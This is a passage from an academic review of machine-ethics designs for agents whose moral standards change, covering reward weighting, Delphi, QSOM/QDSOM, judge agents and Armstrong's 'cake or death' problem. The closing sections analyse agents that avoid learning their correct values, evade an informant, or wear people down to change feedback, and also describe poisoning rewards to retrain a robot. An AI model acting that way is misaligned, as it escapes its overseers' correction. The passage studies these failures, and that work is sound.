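However, Wu and Lin simulated the "human" data, using random walks that followed their own ethical rules. In the room with the babies, the simulated people obeyed these rules with a probability of 0.95. In the task with the cats, the rule was to avoid the cats first and collisions with other cars second, a ranking that many drivers would reject. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover a rule from behaviour that follows it. They do not show whether the behaviour of real people would contain the right rules. It might not, because people also share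 bad habits.

Wu and Lin write that judgements of ethics are likely to be dynamic and that hand-written patterns may become invalid. They suggest keeping a queue of recent observations for each state, so that new behaviour replaces old. When a norm disappears from the data, its bonuses and penalties disappear too. This goes somewhat further than Chaput and colleagues give them credit for, but Wu and Lin did not test it, and a new reward has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning. The learning ended for reasons unrelated to ethics. Their graphs plot the agent's performance against the number of training episodes, with no later phase in which it acts on a fixed policy.

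### A weight large enough to make every best policy ethical

A designer who adds an ethical term to a task reward must decide how much it should count. If the penalty for theft is small compared with the reward for bringing home the shopping, the best policy may be to steal and accept the penalty. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) point out that earlier designs of this kind, including Wu and Lin's, came without a proof that the agent would learn to behave ethically, and they supply one.

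Take the simplest case, with a reward of R₀ + w · R_N. R₀ is the task reward, R_N is −1 for each violation of a norm, and w is the weight. A delivery robot can take an unethical route, which scores 10 on the task with one violation, or an ethical route, which scores 7 with none. It will learn the ethical route if

7 > 10 − w

so w must exceed 3. At exactly 3 the routes tie, and the robot might learn either.

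The full method adds a reward R_E for praiseworthy actions that go beyond what the norms demand, and the agent learns from R₀ + w(R_N + R_E). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on the norms and none does better on praiseworthy actions. Among the ethical policies, they want the agent to learn the one that performs best on the task. They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, some value of w makes every optimal policy ethical in this sense. An unethical policy may beat an ethical one on the task by some amount d, but its ethical score is lower by some amount g, so it earns less total reward once w exceeds d/g. There are finitely many policies, so a designer can find the largest of these ratios and choose a weight above it. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025),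 the designer sets the weight to the smallest value that still gives the guarantee.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with the game in which an agent finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, for which it loses 10 points, move it aside harmlessly, or push it into a bin, for which it gains 10. It also gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses one for every step before that. Because later rewards count for less, the long-run scores at the start are smaller than these numbers:

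| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Any weight above 0.24 stops the agent from throwing rubbish at anyone, but the weight must be above 0.7 for the agent to use the bin. With a weight above 0.7, an agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

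The guarantee covers one set of norms. Return to the delivery robot and suppose that w is 3.5, so it has learned the route that scores 7. The town then adopts a second norm, against driving past the school at noon, and this route breaks it. A third route breaks neither norm but scores only 2. If the designer adds the new norm to R_N, keeps w at 3.5 and trains the robot again, the three scores are

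old unethical route: 10 − 3.5 = 6.5

school route: 7 − 3.5 = 3.5

third route: 2

Adding the new norm makes the robot go back to the unethical route it had been trained to avoid. It will take the third route only if w exceeds 8. A cautious designer who had set w to 100 from the start would not need to recalculate it, but would still have to retrain the robot on the new reward, because its existing policy does not account for the school.

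A new norm can also remove the condition the proof depends on. Suppose that, for hygiene, agents may no longer touch rubbish. The policy with the best record on praiseworthy actions puts rubbish in the bin and so breaks the norm, while any policy that keeps the norm does nothing praiseworthy. No policy is then best on both counts, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a suitable weight exists. Someone has to decide on moral grounds, rather than by calculation, which consideration should take priority.

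Part of the method could still help an agent adapt. To find the weight, the algorithm works out a set of policies, each best for some value of w, but uses the set only to choose a single weight for training. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, explain that keeping such a set lets an agent switch policies when a user's preferences change. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also recommends methods that preserve several trade-offs, so that an agent can remain virtuous when preferences or contexts shift. If people stopped expecting anyone to use the bin, an agent with the stored set could begin to move rubbish aside. It could not respond this way to the school norm, which adds a consideration that was absent when the designer worked out the policies. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that weighs speed,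 cost and comfort when society starts to care about environmental impact. To their knowledge, nobody has yet studied a reward whose number of components can change.

### Delphi and the judgements of crowdworkers

The learning systems described so far choose between a few actions in a small world. Delphi answers moral questions about situations that people describe in ordinary language. To create Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Unicorn, a language model specialised in common-sense questions, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million crowdworker judgements of everyday situations. Delphi learned to predict which judgement people would give. Its answers depend on context, although it does not apply stated principles. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please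 a child as wrong.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of the Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach such models morality explicitly. The comparison shows that training on moral judgements made a large difference, although Delphi had the advantage of learning from the same collection that supplied the test. If public opinion on some practice changed, the stored judgements and Delphi would both be outdated, and Delphi would still score 92.8 per cent. Somebody would have to collect new judgements to detect the change.

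Jiang and colleagues place Delphi within John Rawls's account of moral reasoning, in which people adjust their principles to fit considered judgements and sometimes give up a widely held judgement because it conflicts with justice. Delphi does only the bottom-up part, which is gathering judgements. Its developers are left to make the top-down corrections, which include most of what would count as moral change.

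Delphi's developers put it online as a demonstration, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Its answers were often good but also revealed biases, and Jiang and colleagues later replaced the original model with an improved version, Delphi+. Visitors who asked the same question before and after the replacement could therefore get different answers. The difference came from the developers' correction of faults in the original model. Delphi had not learned from its visitors, and the update was not a response to a change in public morality.

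Such updates do not automatically reach every system that relies on the model. In follow-up studies, researchers used Delphi to steer reinforcement-learning agents towards social norms in text-based stories and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Installing a better version of Delphi on the website does not change an agent that learned its policy with the help of an earlier version. The agent's designers would have to retrain it.

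### Language-model agents trained on moral rewards

Delphi learned from a very large number of individual verdicts, so the standard behind them isn't written down anywhere. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead wrote the standard into the reward. They fine-tuned a small language model, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, by having it play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

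Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A selfish reward, equal to the model's own points, favours defecting against a cooperator, because 4 is more than 3. A utilitarian reward adds up both players' points and favours cooperating with a cooperator, because the total is 6 rather than 4. A deontological reward, based on duty, penalises the model for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, whatever the points. A developer can change the standard by rewriting one line of code, without collecting a million new judgements.

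Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training can undo an earlier strategy. They trained the model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy. Of the six designs, this comes closest to testing a changed standard, because the same parameters had to adapt to a new reward. The result is moderately encouraging for developers who hope to update an agent without starting again. It also suggests that what an agent learned first can still affect its later behaviour, which would be a problem if the earlier lesson were an obsolete norm.

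The test was quite different from a change in a society's moral norms. The researchers switched the reward during training, at a time they chose. They also replaced selfishness with morality, whereas a change of norms replaces one moral standard with another. The experiment does not show whether a model that had learned to avoid betraying cooperators would be easier or harder to retrain for utilitarian ends than a selfish one. It also does not show how stable the new strategy would be if someone later fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose.

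Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other games of the same general form. A fixed agent needs this ability because it must handle new situations using only what it has already learned. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were so similar, and the training so long, that the results do little to show that the model generalises. It also criticises the method for rewarding only the model's choices and ignoring the reasoning behind them. Both objections are fair. A model that cooperates in several payoff tables may have learned something about fairness, or it may only have learned how to respond to payoff tables, and dilemmas in a nursing home would not take that form.

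In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, an overview of the field, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) list as one advantage of bottom-up methods that a machine "can learn continuously to adapt to changing preferences". But their language-model agents stopped learning after 1,000 episodes, and the researchers leave continually learning agents to future work.

### Fixed by design or not studied

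None of the six teams tested a moral agent that was still learning while in use when the norms changed. To that extent, the designs support the first premise of the charge against machine ethics. They give less support to the idea that machine ethicists routinely freeze their agents. Some of the designs keep an element fixed for a reason. The Andersons' programs complete a rule before a machine applies it, and the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues holds only for given rewards. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's agent needs a definite list of utilities because it cannot assign probabilities to possibilities that its designers left out.

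There was no comparable reason for the agents built by Wu and Lin or by Tennant and colleagues to stop learning. Both teams used algorithms that could in principle have kept running, as Chaput and colleagues' agents do when the reward changes. They ended the runs because they had answered their questions about whether an agent could acquire a moral standard in the first place. Delphi is a mixed case because its developers replaced the model but did not set out to test how it would handle changing judgements.

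Related work shows the same neglect. Deschamps and colleagues find that methods for learning a user's preferences generally assume those preferences stay the same, although a self-driving taxi, for instance, gets a new customer with every trip. They name only a few methods that deal with changing preferences, and they discuss ethical embedding as a way to make agents follow norms, not to help them adapt.

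In the table, "fixed by design" covers what the method holds constant, and "not studied" covers what the researchers could have tested but did not.

| Design | What it learns, and from what | Fixed by design | Not studied | What a changed norm requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | A logical rule over duties, from ethicists' verdicts | The rule, once the program has found it | How well the rule ages | People replace outdated verdicts and run the program again |
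| Abel, MacGlashan and Littman | Probabilities of different ethical utilities, from observations and answers | The list of utilities and the model of the world | Utilities that change or are missing from the list | More answers if the norm is on the list and the model allows for change; otherwise a new model |
| Wu and Lin | A policy, from task rewards and typical human behaviour | The thresholds for bonuses and penalties | The queue of recent data; learning in use | New data on behaviour and further training |
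| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | A policy, from task rewards and weighted ethical rewards | The norms and the weight | Norms that change after training | A new reward, a new check of the weight and retraining |
| Delphi, by Jiang and colleagues | Predictions of moral judgements, from 1.7 million examples | The judgements that serve as the standard | Accuracy as public opinion changes | New judgements and a retrained model |
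| Tennant and colleagues | Choices in a repeated game, from moral rewards | The moral theory written into the reward | Learning in use; a switch between two moral standards | A new reward and further fine-tuning |

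## Experiments with agents that keep learning when the moral standard changes

How quickly an agent adapts to new norms depends on how much weight it gives to recent experience. Suppose the nursing-home robot has told families about missed meals 1,000 times and earned a reward of 1 each time, so it values this action at 1. It values telling only the nurse at 0.5, and it always takes the action it values more. Then patients change their minds, and telling the family now earns 0.

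After each trial, the robot moves its estimate Q of the action's value part of the way towards the latest reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If α is always 0.1, every zero reward takes a tenth off the value, and after k of them

Q = 0.9^k

This comes to 0.531 after six trials and 0.478 after seven, so the robot switches after seven. If α is 1/n, where n counts every trial so far, Q is the average of all the rewards the robot has ever received for the action:

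Q = 1000 / (1000 + k)

This average falls below 0.5 only after the robot has told families against the patients' wishes 1,001 times. A frozen robot has α = 0, so it never switches.

Averaging works better while the standard stays the same, because chance errors in the rewards cancel out over time. But the longer a robot that averages its rewards has served, the more slowly it adapts. After 10,000 rewarded trials, it would need 10,001 more to change its habit. It still counts as a continual learner because its learning never ends at a definite time T, but its patients would see little change in its behavior.

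### QSOM and QDSOM

Chaput and colleagues wanted agents with the property Nallur calls continuous learning, so they designed two algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that do not slow down in this way. Both build on Q-learning, which keeps a table of values Q(s, j), one for each action j in each state s. Each value reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards the agent can expect later.

A table is practical only if there are few states and actions. An agent that chooses how much energy a building consumes, in whole watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, has 1,001 options. If it must also choose how much to buy, on the same scale, it has more than a million. Chaput and colleagues therefore combined the table with self-organising maps, an idea they took from earlier work by Andrew Smith.

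A self-organising map is a grid of units, each holding a prototype, which is a list of numbers in the same format as a data point. When a new data point arrives, the closest prototype moves towards it, and the prototypes of neighbouring units on the grid move a little too. The prototypes gradually spread over the regions where data occur, and each data point can then be represented by the number of the unit with the nearest prototype.

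QSOM uses two of these maps. In the version that performed best, the state map has 12 × 12 units, and each prototype describes a situation with 11 numbers, such as the hour, the energy available and the charge of the building's battery. The action map has 3 × 3 units, and each prototype is an action with six parameters, such as how much energy to consume, buy or sell. The table therefore has 144 rows and 9 columns. Chaput explains in *Chapter 4 Learning behaviours* of his doctoral thesis that he preferred this modular design to a single deep network because he wanted to replace or add parts later.

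To act, the agent finds the unit in the state map that is closest to what it observes and looks up the corresponding row of the table. It then picks one of the nine actions at random, with probabilities that favour high values:

P(j) = exp(Q(s, j)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, k)/τ)

where the sum runs over all nine actions k. (Chaput and colleagues print the constant τ, the temperature, outside the exponential, where it would cancel out. This is presumably a slip, and the usual form appears here.) With their temperature of 0.4, an agent that had only two options, with values 0.4 apart, would pick the better one 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the agent adds random noise to the six parameters and carries out the result.

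Learning happens after every action. The agent receives a reward r, observes the new state s′ and compares

r + γ · max Q(s′, j′)

with the old value Q(s, j), where γ is a discount on later rewards and the maximum is over the actions j′ available in s′. If the new figure is higher, the random variation seems to have improved on the prototype, so the action map moves towards the action the agent actually took. If not, the action map stays where it is. The agent then moves Q(s, j) towards the new figure, adjusts the values of similar states and actions to a smaller degree, and moves the state map towards the situation it has just observed.

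Designers normally reduce the learning rates, the size of the neighbourhood that moves with the closest unit, and the temperature during such a process. Chaput and colleagues kept all three constant so that the agent could keep adapting and never settle on a final policy. QDSOM goes further and replaces the ordinary maps with dynamic ones, in which a unit moves more when the data point is far from it. A dynamic map changes little while its input is familiar and reorganises itself when the input changes abruptly.

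Because these settings stay constant, the agent never stops experimenting and keeps choosing some actions that it rates as worse. In QSOM, the noise parameter is 0.06. If this is the variance, as the description of the method implies, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the whole range of each action parameter. A building that stores too much energy for an hour does little harm, but a nursing-home robot built like this would occasionally tell a family something against the patient's wishes to test whether patients still object. Chaput and colleagues do not list this among the limitations of their algorithms, but it would be a serious objection outside a simulation.

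### A neighbourhood whose standard changes twice

The agents manage buildings in a simulated smart grid. One neighbourhood has 20 households, five offices and a school, and a larger one has about four times as many buildings. A local hydropower plant supplies all the buildings, each of which also produces a little energy of its own and can trade with the national grid, whose energy comes from more polluting sources. Energy is scarce most of the time. The buildings' energy needs come from American consumption data, either averaged into one typical day or spread over a year with its seasons.

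Most of the rewards measure what difference an agent makes. For equity, the simulator calculates how evenly comfort is distributed across the neighbourhood, with and without the agent, and the agent's reward is the difference. If equity is 0.90 with a household and would be 0.85 without it, the household's reward is 0.05. A second reward uses a similar comparison to discourage over-consumption. A third is the comfort of the agent's own building, which Chaput and colleagues count as an ethical consideration because hedonism appears in Schwartz's list of human values.

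Two of the seven reward functions change during a run. Until step 2,000, the first rewards agents only for avoiding over-consumption. After that, it rewards them for the average of their scores on avoiding over-consumption and on equity. The second makes the same change at step 2,000 and adds comfort at step 6,000, so that each of the three then counts for a third of the reward.

Chaput and colleagues compared their algorithms with two standard ones. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) trains one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. MADDPG, its version for several agents, lets a central evaluator see everybody's data during training, after which the networks are frozen. Chaput and colleagues rejected central training for their own agents because an agent that never stopped learning would also never stop sharing its residents' data. They ran each algorithm ten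 times on each reward function, in both neighbourhoods and with both kinds of consumption data. The score is the average reward of the whole neighbourhood per step:

| Consumption data and neighbourhood | Changes in the reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical day, small | one | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Typical day, small | two | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
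| Typical day, larger | one | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Typical day, larger | two | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Full year, small | one | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Full year, small | two | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Full year, larger | one | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Full year, larger | two | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM beats DDPG in every row, by 0.06 to 0.12. This suggests that it adapts better, rather than simply being the better algorithm, because on the four constant rewards for which Chaput and colleagues report scores, the two algorithms differ by at most 0.05 in 15 of 16 comparisons. The evidence is stronger for QDSOM, which scores higher than DDPG in all eight comparisons with a changing reward, with a statistically significant difference in six, even though it does no better in 15 of the 16 with a constant reward and sometimes does much worse. QDSOM therefore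 probably has an advantage in adapting.

MADDPG's low scores under changing rewards are weak evidence of how much agents lose when they stop learning, because it also scored only about 0.55 on equity alone, which never changed and on which the other three algorithms reached 0.99 or more. Its memory setting may also have slowed its learning. It learns from up to 50,000 past experiences, so when the standard changed for the second time at step 6,000, the memory could still contain all the agents' experiences under the first standard.

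A better comparison would have been a copy of QSOM that stopped learning at step 2,000. Such a copy might have done rather well. Chaput and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy the over-consumption reward by consuming nothing. If every building did this, comfort would be equally low everywhere, and if the simulator counts that as perfect equity, the first change would cost the agents nothing. After the second change they would earn

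(1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

If the run ended at step 10,000, say, their average would be

(6,000 · 1 + 4,000 · 0.67) / 10,000 ≈ 0.87

QSOM scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on this reward. A neighbourhood that used no electricity could apparently have matched those scores without adapting to anything. QSOM's agents did not do this, since they scored only 0.80 to 0.89 on over-consumption alone.

*Poster IA2 GDRIA 2019* (2019), an early version of the work, supports this doubt about what counts as a good score. Agents that acted at random scored 0.76 on equity, and on three changing rewards the learning agents beat them by only 0.06 to 0.14. The later algorithms and rewards may differ, so one can't subtract the old random scores from the new results. Still, a score near 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score without learning.

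Averaging over a whole run also hides how long the agents take to adapt. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 at every step, except in the 200 steps after each of the two changes, when it earns 0.5. Its average over 10,000 steps is 0.884, a drop that would be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. In a nursing home, those steps could be 400 decisions that patients resent. Chaput and colleagues plot the rewards over time for one scenario, but they report no measure of the delay.

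Chaput and colleagues tuned all four algorithms on the reward that changes twice. This was fair to the competing algorithms, but it meant that the learning rates suited a kind of change the researchers already knew about. The designer of a real robot would have to choose a rate without knowing when people will next change their minds, or by how much. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only one environment, so the success of QSOM and QDSOM might depend on peculiarities of the smart grid.

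### Judges that supply the rewards

In these experiments a formula defines the moral standard, so changing the standard means rewriting the formula. *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022), the thesis that brings this work together, relies on learning algorithms and a set of judges to cope with a changing ethical consensus. The judges are programs that assess what the learners do and reward them accordingly.

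Each judge represents one value. In the smart grid, the four values are affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness (similar comfort for everyone) and security of supply. The designers can add, remove or rewrite a judge while the learners are running. Adding a judge counts as a developer update to the standard, and the learners then adapt their policies by continual learning.

*Chapter 5 Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes two kinds of judge. The first kind uses logical rules to classify each of the six parts of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, the sustainability judge classifies buying up to 100 watts from the national grid as moral and buying more as immoral. Each judge's reward is the number of moral verdicts divided by the total number of moral and immoral verdicts, or 0.5 if all are neutral. For example, if an action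 had only three parts, a judge that found one moral and two neutral would award 1, and a judge that found one moral and two immoral would award 1/3. The learner would receive the average, 2/3.

The second kind of judge uses arguments that can defeat one another. For example, the argument "the agent did not consume too much" is attacked by "the agent consumed more than the average". A third argument, "the agent had been short of energy for several steps", attacks the second, so the first stands again. The judge discards arguments that do not apply to the situation, then those that others have defeated, and compares the number of remaining arguments for and against the action. Designers can easily correct some faults by adding arguments. If a learner hoards energy in one hour to earn praise for giving it away in the next, a designer can add an argument about the hoarding that attacks the argument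 for praise.

Both kinds of judge tend to give coarser feedback than a formula. Suppose a judge approves only if a building consumes no more than 10 per cent above the average. A learner that reduces its excess from 20 to 12 per cent has improved, but its reward stays the same, so it gets no signal to continue in that direction. This could matter a great deal after the norms change, when many learners may be far from meeting a new threshold.

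To test adaptation, Chaput switched judges on and off during the run. In one sequence, he started with only the affordability judge and added the judges for sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In the other, he started with all four and removed them in the same order until only affordability remained. With logical judges, the learners scored almost 1 when only affordability or only security of supply counted, but about 0.5 on inclusiveness. With argument-based judges, they scored above 0.9 in every scenario. Chaput did not compare them with DDPG or MADDPG, and he describes the work as a proof of concept.

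The sequence in which judges drop out is a weak test of continued learning, because an agent that had learned to satisfy all four values would still satisfy the one that remains, even if it had stopped learning at step 2,000. Adding judges is a harder test, although the first addition may be easy because a building that avoids buying from the national grid also saves money.

Neither sequence includes a reversal, in which a judge condemns conduct that it used to praise. Chaput argues that removing one value and adding another amounts to replacing a value, which is true of the mechanism. But the patients in the nursing home came to object to the same reports they used to welcome, rather than adding a consideration to an old list, so the robot has to unlearn a habit that 1,000 rewards have reinforced.

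Averaging the judges' rewards reduces the weight of affordability each time a judge is added, which the designers may not intend. Affordability determines the whole reward at the start, half of it after step 2,000, a third after step 4,000 and a quarter after step 6,000, although nobody decided that it had become less important. A society that begins to care about inclusiveness may want its machines to consider it without caring less about the price of electricity. Somebody would then have to adjust the weights by hand.

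The idea of judging agents goes back to *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021). A French journal article, *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023), returned to it. Both report that the learners comply with the judges' rules even when the rules change. They add little independent support because they come from the same group and also use a simulated smart grid.

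An agent that learns in use also needs ongoing judgement of its behaviour. The learners in the smart grid cannot calculate their own rewards, because equity depends on how comfortable the neighbours are, and the neighbours' data are private. The argument-based judges have access to everyone's data. Chaput concedes that some residents will probably not want to share theirs, and that this may limit how well such a system can judge its learners. A frozen agent doesn't have this problem, since it no longer needs a reward.

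### Correcting an agent's reasons

A learner that receives only a number as feedback must find out what it did wrong by trial and error. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, explores a more direct kind of feedback. Her agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people who have fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

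The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them, and an order of priority among them:

δ₁: someone is in the water → rescue them

δ₂: someone is on the bridge → do not push them in

Suppose the agent has not yet learned δ₁ and carries on with its delivery while someone drowns. A moral judge, which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds δ₁ to its rules. If it later can't obey both rules, it can learn which one takes priority from the judge's verdict on what it did.

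Dargasz separates moral knowledge of this kind from the skills the agent needs to act on it. A neural network learns how to carry out a rescue. The design can use a shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions, to keep the agent from pushing anyone off the bridge.

This separation should make some changes of norm much easier to learn. QSOM has to revise many entries in a table, and the designer has no guarantee that the changes add up to the new norm. Dargasz's agent can acquire a new reason from one corrected case and apply it wherever the same morally relevant fact occurs. Its rules also show what it now treats as important, which is hard to tell from a table of 1,296 numbers.

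But an agent of this type could learn a new norm in a moment and still need a long period of training before it could comply. If the new norm were a duty to warn people before they step onto the bridge, for instance, the agent would also have to learn how to warn them.

The moral judge in the prototype is a rule-based program that Dargasz used to simulate the feedback process. This is reasonable for a first implementation, but it makes the feedback more consistent than a group of people's would be. People could disagree with each other, or one of them might object to an action for a reason that the agent cannot represent. In the running example, feedback adds a reason or settles a priority. But if a society drops a norm, its machines need to give up the corresponding reason, and they may not do so if the judge merely stops mentioning it.

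### Wrong feedback and stable values

A high learning rate is an advantage for the nursing-home robot only if the feedback is right. At a rate of 0.1, the robot changes its conduct after seven zero rewards, whether they come from patients with new views, a faulty sensor or somebody who wants to mislead it.

Random errors are the easier problem. Suppose patients still welcome the reports, but one reward in ten is wrongly recorded as 0. A robot that values reporting at 1 then needs seven errors in a row to switch, and the chance that the next seven rewards are all wrong is

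0.1^7 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million. Errors scattered among correct rewards can also bring the value down, but most of the time it will recover. At QSOM's rate of 0.6, however, a single error reduces the value from 1 to 0.4, and this simple robot would switch at once. Since it always takes the action it values more, it would not try reporting again and would never discover the mistake. QSOM itself has some protection, because it chooses at random among its actions and so returns to the ones it has abandoned. The constant experimenting that would be objectionable in a nursing home is also what allows the agent to recover from an error.

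Malicious feedback is harder to deal with because it doesn't arrive at random. Somebody who controls the rewards for a single afternoon can supply seven zeros in a row. With a lower learning rate, an attacker would need more zeros, but the robot would also adapt to legitimate reform more slowly by the same amount, because the rewards alone don't distinguish reform from an attack. After 1,000 trials, the averaging robot is almost immune to such an attack, for the same reason that it takes another 1,001 trials to respond to a real change in its patients' feedback.

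Chaput deals with one type of wrong feedback, the badly designed judge. He considered paying learners the lowest of the judges' rewards so that they could not neglect any value. But if a faulty judge can never award more than 0.2, every other judge soon awards more than that, and the learner receives 0.2 whatever it does. His remedy is to choose one judge's reward at random, with a probability proportional to how far it falls short of 1. If the rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the chance that the learner receives the lowest is

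0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.75

This lets some useful feedback through, but most of the feedback still comes from the most dissatisfied judge. As the learner does better by the sound judges' standards, a larger share of its feedback comes from the faulty judge.

Other safeguards depend on people. With argument-based judges, a designer who monitors the learner can see which arguments applied at each step and notice, for example, that it alternates between hoarding and generosity. In later work, Chaput lets residents decide how their own agent should settle conflicts between values, and he tests the method on invented user profiles. He asks, but does not answer, whether users could choose their preferences so cleverly that the agent ignores a moral value altogether, whether designers should allow this, and how they could prevent it.

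Dargasz's agent acts on explicit reasons, so one mistaken verdict could give it a rule that applies in every situation with the same feature. A supervisor can at least read the faulty rule and object to it. In QSOM, by contrast, the effect of a single mistaken reward fades as correct ones follow. Dargasz claims that her agent's actions are morally justifiable, assuming it learns to reason soundly, and that learning depends on the judge.

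These cases show that tracking a standard differs from keeping values stable. An agent tracks well if the standard it acts on stays close to the one the feedback currently expresses. Its values are stable if the commitments that ought to last do last, even when the feedback moves away from them. A perfect tracker would become cruel as soon as the rewards favoured cruelty. The smart-grid experiments measure tracking, which QSOM does reasonably well. They couldn't measure stability, because agents were scored against the current reward, whether or not it was right. An agent that refused to follow a corrupt change would have received a low score.

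In these experiments, too, the change of standard comes from outside the agents. The researchers set the reward formula to switch at steps 2,000 and 6,000, and a configuration file determines when judges are added or removed. Nothing a building does can hasten, delay or prevent a change. The experiments therefore don't cover cases where the agent itself brings about the change, such as the robot that wears its patients down until they stop complaining.

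There are two small exceptions, both apparently unintended. One of Chaput's methods for turning arguments into a reward divides by the largest number of arguments that has so far applied at once. This number depends partly on what the learners do, so their conduct can alter the scale. The same action may be worth a half early in the run and a third later, although no one has changed a norm. The other exception concerns arguments that compare a building with the average. If one building doubles its consumption, the argument that it uses 20 per cent more than the average will soon count against it, but if all the buildings double their consumption together, the average doubles too and the argument applies to the same buildings as before.

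## Theory of agents that can influence or rewrite their own values

An agent that is learning new values already has some, and these may give it a reason to influence what it learns, if it can. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), the source of the only "Yes" for continuous learning in Nallur's table, contrasts learning values with learning facts. A robot looking for the kitchen gains nothing by deceiving itself about where the kitchen is. But a robot that is still learning whether to report missed meals may do better, by its present values, if it never hears a certain answer. Armstrong expects the problem to be more acute for agents that learn while they work, because they act on their present values as they learn and so have many chances to affect what they learn.

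### Cake or death

In Armstrong's thought experiment, an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One counts cakes, the other counts deaths, and the agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It may first ask which function is correct, and it accepts whatever answer it gets. To choose an action a, it computes

Σ P(w | a) · Σ u(w) · P(u is correct | w)

where the first sum runs over possible worlds w and the second over the candidate utility functions u.

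If the agent does not ask, both functions keep a weight of 0.5. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it causes the deaths. If it asks and considers both answers equally likely, it expects

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2

because in each case it will act on the function it then knows to be correct. It therefore asks, as its designers would hope.

A small mistake in the formula reverses this. Suppose the designer makes the probability of correctness depend on the agent's present evidence instead of on the world it ends up in. Both functions then keep a weight of 0.5 even in worlds where the agent has heard the answer, and asking is worth only

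0.5 · (0.5 · 1) + 0.5 · (0.5 · 3) = 1

Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent never asks. It judges its later actions by its current values. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

The correct formula does not help with the sophisticated version, in which the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If the agent asks, it will make one cake, worth 1, whereas if it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths, which it still values at 1.5 because its values change only when it receives an answer, even if it can predict that answer. So it avoids the question and kills three people. If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, it would expect 3 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, and would give up almost 1.5 units for an answer it can already predict.

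Armstrong's correction borrows a rule from probability theory. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of something should be convinced of it today. In the same way, the agent's present probability that u is correct must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after any action a:

P(u) = E[P(u) after a]

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

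An agent can satisfy this rule and still have a reason to avoid learning what is moral. Suppose that, of cake and death, it can make three units of the easier option or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three units of the easier option, which has a 0.5 chance of being moral, so it expects 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. A reliable informant is about to reveal that the harder option is the moral one. The agent would then make one unit of that option, worth only 1, so it has a reason to avoid the informant. The rule still holds because the agent does not yet know which option is harder, so cake and death each keep an average probability of 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact h, such as "death is the easier option".

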